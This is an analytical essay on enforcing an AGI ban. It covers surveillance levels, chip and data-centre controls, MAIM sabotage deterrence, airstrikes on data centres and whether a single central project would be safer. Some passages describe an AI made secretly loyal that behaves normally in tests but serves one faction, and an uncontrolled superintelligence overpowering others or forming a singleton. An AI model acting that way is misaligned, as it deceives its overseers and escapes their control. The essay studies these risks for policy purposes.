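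Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could threaten a free society in two opposite ways. A government that had it could monitor and control people to a degree never seen before. If private groups had it, the state might lose its authority and become unable to govern. They look for these effects in individual officials' decisions, the organisation of agencies, and the channels through which citizens influence the government. Officials' decisions matter a great deal for a police state, because an official who decides cases has some discretion and can delay or quietly ignore an unjust order, whereas software that replaces him will normally do what its operators configured it to do.

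AI also makes surveillance cheap. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers for a population of around 16 million, but most conversations still went unheard. Freedom tags for the same population would record every conversation and, at Bostrom's hypothetical price, cost about $2.2 billion a year.

A ban on AGI would prevent only part of this. Existing models can already transcribe recordings and search them for suspicious remarks, and the draft treaty would let people, including the police, keep using them. So a government enforcing the ban could still use AI for very intrusive surveillance, but not to replace its whole civil service and army.

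Surveillance could also spread without a ban, or even without a strong state. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that if governments stay as slow as they are now, AI will cause them to break up or shrink to a few core functions. Private organisations would then provide security, including protection against the misuse of AI. The essay's model is the airport, a small surveillance state that people choose to enter. On this view, even without a ban or a despotic state, people might be on camera for most of the day.

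### Watching chips instead of people

Barnett's tax-haven comparison works less well for AGI than it seems, at least for now. A country can become a tax haven by passing a law, but to become a haven for AGI it needs thousands of advanced chips, which a handful of companies can refuse to supply. As long as that is true, a coalition that controls the chip supply can hold most other countries to the ban without policing anyone who lives there. The main exception is China, which is building its own supply chain and would have to join by choice.

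Controlling chips also has little effect on private life, because few individuals own anything close to the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Carlsmith describes the mechanisms needed to control compute as already somewhat scary, since they give an international body power over a very valuable technology. But like nuclear inspections, they target factories, shipments and buildings.

The second premise, that training will become cheap, is probably right in the long run, but how soon is very uncertain. If the catch-up estimates are right, controls on chips alone might hold for a few years. Barnett's conclusion is about bans that last more than a few decades, so someone could accept all his premises and still want a pause of five or ten years.

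### Illegal research in free countries

The third premise, about free speech, raises the question of whether a free country can outlaw research. Carlsmith points out that governments already do, for example with research on chemical and biological weapons. Democracies have enforced such laws for decades without becoming police states. He thinks a government that bans something and seriously tries to enforce the ban usually deters most people. Illegal AI research would be more tempting than research on these weapons and harder to detect, but he is fairly optimistic about what a committed government could do within its own borders.

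Deterring most people might not be enough, though. Bostrom observes that even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder don't prevent all of it. If one successful violation could defeat an AGI ban, the police would have to prevent illegal research more reliably than they have ever prevented murder. They would have far more opportunities to notice an AGI project, because building AGI with present methods would take a skilled team, a great many chips and months of work, whereas a murder can take one person a minute. That advantage shrinks as building AGI takes fewer people, fewer chips or less time.

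Even incomplete restrictions on research can be useful. Researchers make progress partly by reading one another's work, so a ban on publication would slow down even the people who ignored it. Such restrictions would limit academic freedom. Scher and colleagues hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restrictions within AI might have to be fairly broad. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A democracy can evidently have such powers and remain a democracy, but officials have abused them, as they did when they used security clearances against nuclear scientists because of their opinions.

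Nobody has a good answer for governments that want to be certain a ban is being obeyed. Carlsmith writes that to be highly confident that no illicit algorithmic research is happening, even within one country, they would need a surveillance apparatus that "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". He thinks this would be true even if AI did the watching and protected people's privacy. This is a significant concession, because he supports considerable effort to make governments able to restrain AI. He doesn't recommend the surveillance, and the need for it is one reason he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

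So Barnett's third premise holds for a ban that must never fail. But ordinary law enforcement would probably be enough for a ban meant to discourage most researchers and slow down the rest, though it would still mean a real loss of scientific freedom.

### Would AGI itself be worse for freedom?

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, have a reply that doesn't depend on any of these premises. They agree that a government could misuse powers to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". On that course, they say, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps together with a government agency. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

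The reply applies only if somebody can control superintelligence, and the treaty's drafters think that developers are not on course to manage it. If they are right, the present course leads to no dictator, because it leads to no human government at all. The reply is therefore strongest against people like Barnett, who expect AI to remain manageable, because the more reliably AI does what its owners want, the more it matters who owns it.

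Even then, "far greater" is a strong claim, and the paper doesn't estimate either risk. Which risk is greater depends largely on how far ahead the leading project gets. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leader will be more powerful relative to the rest of the world if AI progress is faster, lasts longer and depends less on outsiders. Nobody knows which of these conditions will hold, but Forethought thinks the evidence doesn't rule out very rapid, sustained and concentrated progress. If several companies and countries stayed roughly level, none could easily dominate the others, and the powers created to enforce a ban might be the larger threat.

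Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss permanent authoritarianism as a minor matter next to extinction. He expects international enforcement to bring "unprecedented risks of abuse", because it would have to overcome extreme commercial and geopolitical pressure. To reduce those risks, he suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates for powers. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest narrow powers under multilateral control.

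Expiry clauses don't fit easily into a treaty with no end date, but governments could apply them only to the investigative powers. The limits on training could continue indefinitely, while the powers to interview researchers or search premises lapsed every few years unless legislatures renewed them. A frightened legislature could still renew everything, as legislatures often have with emergency powers against terrorism, but the renewals would at least force a regular public debate about whether the powers were still necessary.

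### Four levels of intrusion

"Surveillance" can mean anything from inspecting chip factories to making everyone wear a camera, and both sides sometimes argue as if a ban had to involve one of these extremes. The table separates four levels of surveillance, each including the ones above it.

| Whom or what inspectors watch | People under scrutiny | What gets past them | Evidence that would justify the next level |
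|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip factories** | A few companies and their customers | Chips already sold | Enough chips missing from the records to train a dangerous model |
| **Data centres** | Owners of large clusters and people who rent them | Small clusters and better methods | Small permitted models catching up with the forbidden ones |
| **Researchers** | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Unknown amateurs and secret state projects | Dangerous AI that people can train on ordinary computers, or that can do the research itself |
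| **Everyone** | Anyone with a computer | Governments that cheat | None, because there is no further level |

#### From factories to data centres

Controlling chip factories would hardly be enough to enforce a ban, because companies have already sold so many chips. The case for watching data centres is therefore strong from the first day. It would weaken if old chips wore out and nearly all the new ones were tracked.

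For ordinary people, the main worry at this level is what inspectors might learn about them, since hospitals, banks and private individuals all use data centres. Inspectors need to know whether the chips are training a forbidden model, and they can find that out without reading anyone's medical records. Data-centre inspections are a good place to try Bostrom's idea of a system that reveals only the necessary facts, and only when several independent parties consent. Secure controls inside chips might eventually do much of the checking, but they don't exist yet.

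#### From data centres to researchers

The draft treaty would restrict research from the start, but governments that cared more about academic freedom could wait for evidence that chip controls were failing before restricting it. Inspectors could get that evidence fairly directly, because developers of medium-sized models would have to show them their code. Inspectors could then see whether models trained with the same compute were improving each year. A developer using a method that wasn't on the approved list would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research, and inspectors would have found it without interviewing anybody.

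A drop in the computing power needed for training would justify moving to the next level of restrictions, and so would a technique for training large models on small clusters that are far apart. But if the evidence came as one large breakthrough, waiting for it would mean that the restrictions arrived after the breakthrough was widely known. Whether it is better to wait or act earlier depends on how likely sudden breakthroughs are, which the historical record shows only roughly.

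Restrictions at this level are serious for AI specialists, who might have to report a change of job, sit through interviews with foreign officials and keep some results secret for an entire career. But the group is small, and most of them could move to permitted work on medicine or self-driving cars. A country that treated 20,000 scientists this way would be less free, but nobody would normally call it a police state for that reason alone.

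#### From researchers to everyone

Watching only the specialists would be useless if people could train AGI on home computers, which the treaty's drafters fear will happen if methods keep improving at the historical rate. It would also be useless if AI could do the research without expert help, because the necessary skills would no longer belong to a small group that inspectors can list. AI that can do the research may come sooner than AGI training on home computers. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for much of their own research, and a ban would not delete the models that people had downloaded before it began.

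Governments could take intermediate steps, such as requiring manufacturers to build limits into new graphics cards or monitoring only certain people. Bostrom suggests in a note that only those on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the tags. But old cards would remain in use for years, and a list works only if the authorities know whom to put on it. At the last level, with a camera on every person, encryption would not protect anyone because, as Bostrom points out, the authorities could watch people type.

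Governments could also refuse to take this step and let the ban end. The treaty's drafters, who object to monitoring home computers, seem to prefer that. They expect that world leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Because governments have this option, Barnett's argument gives a good reason to think that a very long ban would need a police state, but doesn't show that every ban leads to one.

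The risk is that governments would adopt mass surveillance gradually. Bostrom thinks a society could drift into near-total surveillance without any crisis, just because each new kind of monitoring was convenient. A ban would give officials a permanent argument for each further step, and they might sincerely believe that human survival depended on that step. As a precaution, the treaty itself could name the highest permitted level of surveillance and require every member's legislature to approve anything beyond it. The current draft treaty includes an emergency power to change limits without the council's approval. That power may be sensible for limits measured in FLOP, but it would be much more dangerous for limits on whose computers the police could search.

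Even under universal surveillance, the governments operating it could still run secret AGI projects. Bostrom says that perfect control within each country's borders does nothing to solve rivalries between states. Preventing secret government projects would take an authority that could inspect and overrule every government, which is much closer to the single world government that Caplan considered the most dangerous case.

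## Could enforcing a ban start a war?

No authority can overrule every government, so a ban would depend on what its members did when a country refused to join or threw out the inspectors. They could cut off its trade and its supply of chips, but such pressure works slowly. A country that already had a data centre with 100,000 H100s, running efficiently, could pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP about three hours after the inspectors left, and could perform 1,000 times as much computation in just under four months.

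That is why most serious proposals include some role for force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows it as a last resort. Carlsmith thinks even a friendly agreement may need to be backed by the threat of a cyber or physical attack, because rivals will trust each other more if they know they could stop a country that broke its word.

### Airstrikes on rogue data centres

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in his 2023 TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, with no exception for their own armed forces. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

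Yudkowsky then ranked preventing extinction by AI "above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He said that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely, though he did not ask them to start a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, kept this position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They put diplomacy first, but if a country went ahead regardless, they would want the treaty's members to destroy its data centre even under threat of nuclear retaliation, because they think a data centre could kill more people than nuclear weapons. Their case for force is much weaker for anyone who doesn't share their near-certainty that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

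### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect threats of force to arise even without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

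They reason that rivals would have a motive to attack whether the project was going to succeed or fail. A state that controlled superintelligence alone might develop weapons that neutralised everyone else's nuclear deterrent, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure Russia or China. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. Rivals also have the means to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax.

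The attacks would escalate in steps. The last column of the table draws mainly on MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique that applies standard deterrence theory to the proposal.

| Step | What the attacker does | Limits and dangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Watches a rival's progress | Spies may misread what they see |
| **Covert sabotage** | Corrupts a training run | Developers can go back to the last good copy |
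| **Open cyberattack** | Destroys chips or cuts their power | Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach |
| **Physical attack** | Hits data centres with missiles or drones | Other sites survive, and the victim knows it is under attack |
| **Wider hostilities** | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | The conflict may become a general war |

The three authors don't expect this balance to stay stable by itself. They want each state to tell its rivals in advance how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want states not to harden their data centres against attack, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They say governments should also learn to tell a dangerous project from an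 ordinary AI service, and could later add inspections and joint off-switches.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI project, and so does a state that ignores the threat and is sabotaged. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) therefore doubt that the threat would stop a determined rival. A failed attempt does waste money and time, but a state that values success at ten times that loss should still go ahead unless it thinks the sabotage has more than a 91% chance of working.

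MIRI doubts that sabotage can be nearly that reliable. The MIRI author had taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and spying, cyberattacks and even missiles only slowed development, never halting it. A few war games are thin evidence, but if their results hold in practice, a state that wants to deter its rival will have to threaten more than the AI project itself. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, and they generally think it more likely to escalate than deterrence by denial, which threatens only to make the project fail.

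Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push a rival towards safer ones, and protecting a project from sabotage would use up resources that could have gone into research. This is a fair answer if the main goal is to gain time. They add that if the rival hardened its data centres anyway, other states would know it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps". They don't say what those steps are, but by then few options would be left except missiles and a wider war.

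Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney object that a victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the project fails either way. But a government that can't identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country, which makes escalation a greater risk.

### Red lines and blind spots

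A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks's main example of such a trigger is fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. MIRI objects that this red line comes very late, when there may be little time left to respond. Developers also approach the red line gradually. AI already does part of their research, and no single increase in its share would clearly justify an attack.

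Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is sudden and plainly hostile, whereas companies improve their models every few months for ordinary commercial reasons.

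Rivals would also have trouble seeing how close anyone was to the line. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm that matters more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude it was about to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a real breakthrough and do nothing. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because information about a rival's progress would also help the spy's own country catch up.

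Inspectors could correct many of these mistakes, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to admit them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and it needs the inspectors to detect it. The state could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that is closer to blackmail than to the limited sabotage MAIM is supposed to involve.

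Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it is a weaker reply to someone who would rather negotiate a ban, because a ban would put inspectors in the data centres before a crisis began. MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip factories or to the concentration of chips in data centres. Those are easier to see and disable, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

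### Hardening and the pressure to strike first

Deterrence by sabotage works only within a narrow range of security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a project has to be secure enough to keep its models from criminals and terrorists, but not so secure that foreign governments can't watch it and damage it. Companies have their own reasons to tighten security beyond that range. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run partly to protect its weights from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for deterrence over a race, concedes that if projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, "a dangerously unstable situation". Carlsmith also calls the arrangement dangerously unstable, for much the same reason, though he sees an advantage in restraint that could grow out of existing rivalries without any central authority.

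A state that expects its rival's defences to improve has a reason to attack while it still can. Arnold also describes a spiral of fear in which each side expects the other to strike if it believes superintelligence is close, and so decides to strike first. A government might believe it would lose everything by waiting for better information, though waiting is sensible in most crises. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that even a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

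Some RAND researchers would deal with this by making AI projects harder to disable, the opposite of what MAIM requires. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict through resilience, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Both superpowers, for example, put missiles in submarines, where a surprise attack couldn't destroy them, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

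This might well make war less likely, but it conflicts with enforcing a ban. If a data centre can survive an attack, a coalition can't shut it down when its owner breaks the agreement. Frelinger and Mueller also want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, so they aren't proposing a ban.

### A small state or a great power

If the United States and China had both joined a ban and a small country started a forbidden project, the two could probably keep that country from getting enough chips. If they had to attack anyway, probably no great power would defend the target, and a country without nuclear weapons could do only limited harm in return. People might still die, perhaps in an attack based on faulty intelligence, and the country might continue the project in secret, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor. But the conflict would probably stay local, unless the country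 was North Korea or another nuclear power protected it.

An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be far more dangerous. The country attacked couldn't be sure that no more missiles were coming, or that none were nuclear, and its leaders would be under enormous pressure to hit back. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is crucial whether both countries join the ban voluntarily or a coalition led by one coerces the other. He warns that the more an agreement relies on force, the greater the risk of a great-power war, which could threaten humanity's entire future, especially once armies have more destructive AI-powered weapons.

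Whether a strike on a data centre is worth the risk of war depends heavily on which country it is in. Suppose, to use invented numbers, there is a 50% chance that the intelligence about a banned AGI project there is correct, a 20% chance that such a project would cause human extinction if left alone, and a 50% chance that a strike would prevent this. The strike then reduces the risk of extinction by five percentage points. If nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction, the strike does more good than harm only if it has less than a 10% chance of starting one. A strike on a small country without nuclear weapons would probably meet that condition, but one on China or the United States might not.

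Someone who puts the danger of the project at 95% instead of 20% could accept almost a 48% chance of nuclear war, which explains how Yudkowsky can reach a conclusion that horrifies people who share most of his values. The calculation also depends on what the attack achieves. If it delays the project by a year and nobody uses that year, it may prevent nothing.

### Data centres built to be disabled

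Carlsmith suggests that countries could build their approved data centres where others could destroy them if the agreement broke down. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours remote sites, so that an attack wouldn't kill nearby civilians. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan to spread nuclear plants among rival nations was based on a related idea.

Data centres that are exposed to attack could make an agreement more stable, because a country would know that it might lose its chips if it threw out the inspectors. Attacking a data centre also leaves the victim's missiles intact, unlike a successful nuclear first strike. If China destroyed America's data centres, the United States could destroy China's the next day, so neither would get ahead by striking first.

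That protection has gaps. A country with a large hidden cluster could gain from destroying all the declared ones, including its own. A country whose AI had already given it strong missile defences might expect to escape retaliation. Because few people would die in an attack on a remote site, a nervous government might attack on weaker evidence than it would require before bombing a city. Even an attack that killed nobody immediately might do widespread harm, since hospitals and banks could depend on the same chips.

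Joint off-switches would let the parties disable a data centre without attacking it. But each country would have to be sure that its rival couldn't use the switch as a weapon, that hackers couldn't reach it, and that the owner of the chips couldn't disconnect it. Current chips probably aren't secure enough for that, so until better ones exist, a country that wanted to shut down a rival's data centre would have to use sabotage or bombs.

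## Would a single controller be safer?

Some people who fear loss of control but think a ban is hopeless favour a single controller, because the only organisation building advanced AI would have no rival data centre to sabotage or bomb. But this would still require a ban on everyone else building AGI. Somebody would have to track chips and monitor researchers, much as under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, except that one builder would be exempt.

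### Why one project might take more care

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams neglect safety because a rival might overtake them. A team without rivals can spend as long on safety as it likes. Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for one to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, the failures are independent, and any one of them is fatal for everyone. Five projects then carry a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 20% for one.

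*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 forum post, argues for putting governments in charge because fewer builders would mean fewer reckless releases and less misuse, and because governments usually have more patience than companies. But it warns that a race between hostile governments could cancel these advantages.

A single project would also have only one set of model weights to protect from thieves. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* questions whether this would help. A merged project would run fewer systems but might have as many components to secure. It could afford better protection, though a government could also help several companies protect themselves. Spies would also have more reason to attack it, perhaps earlier and with more resources.

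*AI centralization and the one ring* sets out to present only the case against a single project, but it concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton, the extreme form of central control, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful machine would each be a singleton. A project that lost control of its superintelligence could therefore still produce a singleton, with no human in charge.

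Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states may never solve together. His main argument against one is that "all the eggs are in one basket". A bad singleton would face none of the foreign pressure that helped end earlier tyrannies. He adds that trying to create a singleton by force is dangerous while others still have the power to resist.

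Other countries would still have armies and nuclear weapons, so a monopoly on AGI would not be a singleton at first. In a work-in-progress note on world government, Forethought describes how it could become one. Somebody has to decide what rules the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's board the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a second superintelligence. Nobody could then force the board to hand power back, though it could still choose to.

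Forethought calls these abilities speculative. The scenario also assumes that alignment works, and it depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No higher authority can do that to a national project, but other countries could still restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. An international project would have more internal checks, but if it included the whole chip supply chain, countries outside it would lose much of that leverage.

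### Who would hold the monopoly?

#### One nation

In the American version, the government would tighten security at AI companies, restrict exports and bring the leading developers into one national project. The project would probably automate AI research first and use the results to build superintelligence. The United States could then prevent other countries from catching up.

This wouldn't have to begin with nationalisation. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which officials visit each company and politely ask to be kept informed. Existing laws on exporting military technology would give the companies good reason to agree, and the government could take formal control later.

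For the plan to work, the project has to keep its lead, survive sabotage, prevent theft, stay in control of AI that is improving itself, and then turn technical superiority into a stable world order. If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole plan would work about one time in three.

#### A coalition of democracies

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies, in a passage Carlsmith quotes. The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to hardware. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Carlsmith points out that Amodei was not writing mainly about safety, but adds that such a coalition could also use its power to slow AI down.

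Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested something similar that year. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of advanced AI and a promise that nobody would interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

Both plans put off negotiating with China until China has little left to bargain with. The Soviet Union was in a comparable position when it rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb instead. A country that saw such an offer coming might also prefer to sabotage the country in the lead while it still could.

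#### An international project

Some people have proposed a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European centre for particle physics. If the United States and China both belonged to it and shared their methods, the race between them would end.

Forethought's note instead favours a coalition of democratic countries that would exclude other states from its governance. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would renegotiate it after a set number of years, once they had AGI to advise them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

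Each member of the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes were allocated by population, a country could take control by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, a person in any of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

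Forethought's case for leaving out most of the world is weaker. It argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds little more. By that measure, excluding most of humanity matters little, but the people excluded would probably disagree, and their governments would have more reason to attack the project or steal its weights. Forethought recognises this danger and wants the project to offer outsiders major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It is hard to see what would make such promises credible if the project might soon be able to disarm everyone.

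Forethought argues that these features become more desirable if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, but it doesn't claim that this coalition is the best option overall.

#### Several states watching one institution

A 2026 proposal is meant to provide the benefits of a single project without requiring trust in it. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few remote sites, develop AI there and share it with its members. The organisation itself could use the most advanced systems only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence against misuse.

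The organisation could cut off a member that broke the rules, and the members could shut down the organisation's chips. Perhaps 30% of members would be enough for a shutdown, so a majority could not protect a dangerous project. As a last resort, any state with the means could destroy the sites with missiles.

These checks have drawbacks. A bloc with 30% of the votes could threaten to switch off everyone's AI unless it got its way, and only states with long-range weapons would hold the final check. The off-switches would also need more secure chips than exist today. The proposal suggests that countries such as France and Britain press others to join by announcing in advance what might lead them to intervene, which could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Its author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

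### A coup from inside the project

Voting shares and expiry dates matter only if the people inside the project have to obey them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many other people to cooperate, and some of them could refuse.

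In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but its members got in and voted the decree down within three hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted, and part to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots and software designed to obey the president would have carried out the same orders fully.

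Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI adds to the danger. First, leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys them personally. Second, someone could make an AI secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally in tests but served them when it mattered. Such an AI might pass this loyalty on to successors it helped design. Third, a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons development.

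A single project makes the last of these much more likely, because no other organisation has comparable AI to resist with. It may also make secret loyalties harder to find. Protecting the weights from foreign spies means giving fewer people access to them, so fewer people could notice that a colleague had tampered with the training. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

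Hadshar and Davidson had earlier reached a similar view, with less confidence, when they considered merging the Western projects. They found it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall but, according to Forethought, tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

### One point of failure

A single project also relies entirely on one system. Whether this makes loss of control more likely depends on whether a well-behaved AI could stop a rogue one.

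Suppose again that each project has an independent 20% chance of failure. If one failure is enough to cause disaster, two projects carry a 36% risk and one carries 20%, so centralising is safer. But if either project's AI could contain the other's, disaster would require both to fail. Two projects would then carry a 4% risk, and centralising would multiply the risk by five.

People who expect the first uncontrolled superintelligence to overpower everything else within days will prefer one project, while those who expect AI to improve more gradually have a better case for several. In practice, the difference between one project and several would be smaller than these figures suggest, because developers copy one another's methods and their systems might well fail in the same way.

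A single project could imitate some of this variety by having separate teams train different models and use them to check one another. Replacing outside critics would be harder, because rival companies have an incentive to point out each other's mistakes, while everyone in a merged project may want to believe its one expensive system is safe.

### Racing to be the only one

A single project may at first intensify the race it is meant to end. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* warns that centralising American development might provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. China might also try harder to steal the project's model weights.

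Centralising could also make it harder to use a lead. If the American government justified the project as a way to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would look like surrender, even if the project was further ahead than separate companies would have been. Hadshar and Davidson therefore can't tell whether a single Western project would increase or reduce racing.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level can be at most its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a bigger lead doesn't improve safety if enmity grows faster. As an invented example, suppose a merger doubles the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also raises enmity from 0.4 to 1, because the winner may now rule the world. The maximum safety level falls from 0.25 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 80%.

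Whether a monopoly would be safer therefore depends largely on how it comes about. If the United States and China merged their projects by agreement, both the lead and the reason for racing would disappear. But if one of them tried to win a monopoly, the other would have more to fear from losing than it does now.

### Licensing AI without owning it

Central control of AI doesn't require a central AI project. Carlsmith separates the power to approve new AI from the power to use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs that competing companies make. An AI regulator could work the same way. Each developer would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system was safe, and could not proceed without approval. The companies would still compete and keep their secrets from one another. The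 regulator could stop any of them, but would have no powerful AI of its own that it could use to take over.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this arrangement within one country, but nobody is neutral enough to be the regulator between rival states. The American government would assume that anything it showed to Chinese inspectors would reach Chinese developers.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would. They can weigh and test uranium without learning about warhead design, but a safety case for an AI system may describe the methods its developer wants to hide.

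There are a few ways around the problem, and each has a serious drawback. Countries could share all their methods, which would leave nothing to leak, but the leader would lose its lead and the countries would end up close to running a joint project. An AI could examine the safety case and report only its verdict, but both governments would have to trust it. Or one coalition could regulate everyone else and keep its own methods secret. That would solve the leaks by giving the coalition both kinds of power, which is the concentration Carlsmith fears most.

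A ban is easier to regulate than continued development. To find forbidden training runs, inspectors need to know where the chips are and roughly what they are doing. They need the details of advanced systems only to decide whether someone may build one. As long as the regulator refuses every request, it can stay separate from the builders, but this becomes harder when members want to lift the ban.

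Another idea is to limit the monopoly to pre-training. One closely supervised project would produce the basic models, and competing companies would adapt and sell them. The project could not charge monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying. The arrangement would remove many of the commercial dangers of a monopoly. But the project's staff would still see each new model before anyone else, and someone would have to make sure they didn't use it.

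### How centralisation compares with a ban

The table compares a ban with the main kinds of central project. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that each arrangement gets started.

| | Loss of control | Tyranny | War | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global ban** | Low while it holds | Depends on how far surveillance spreads | Low if both great powers join freely, high if one has to force the other | A few years with chip controls, longer only if research slows too |
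| **US national project** | High, because it has to win a race | High | High, because rivals may attack before it finishes | As long as its lead, or indefinitely if it wins |
| **Coalition of democracies** | High at first, for the same reason | Moderate for members, high for outsiders | High | Similar, but members could also fall out |
| **Joint project with the US and China** | Moderate, with no great-power race | Moderate to high, with few outside checks | Low until a member leaves | Until a member leaves and takes the shared methods with it |
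| **One institution checked by several states** | Moderate | Lower, if the checks work | Uncertain, because states keep the option to strike | Depends on secure off-switches |

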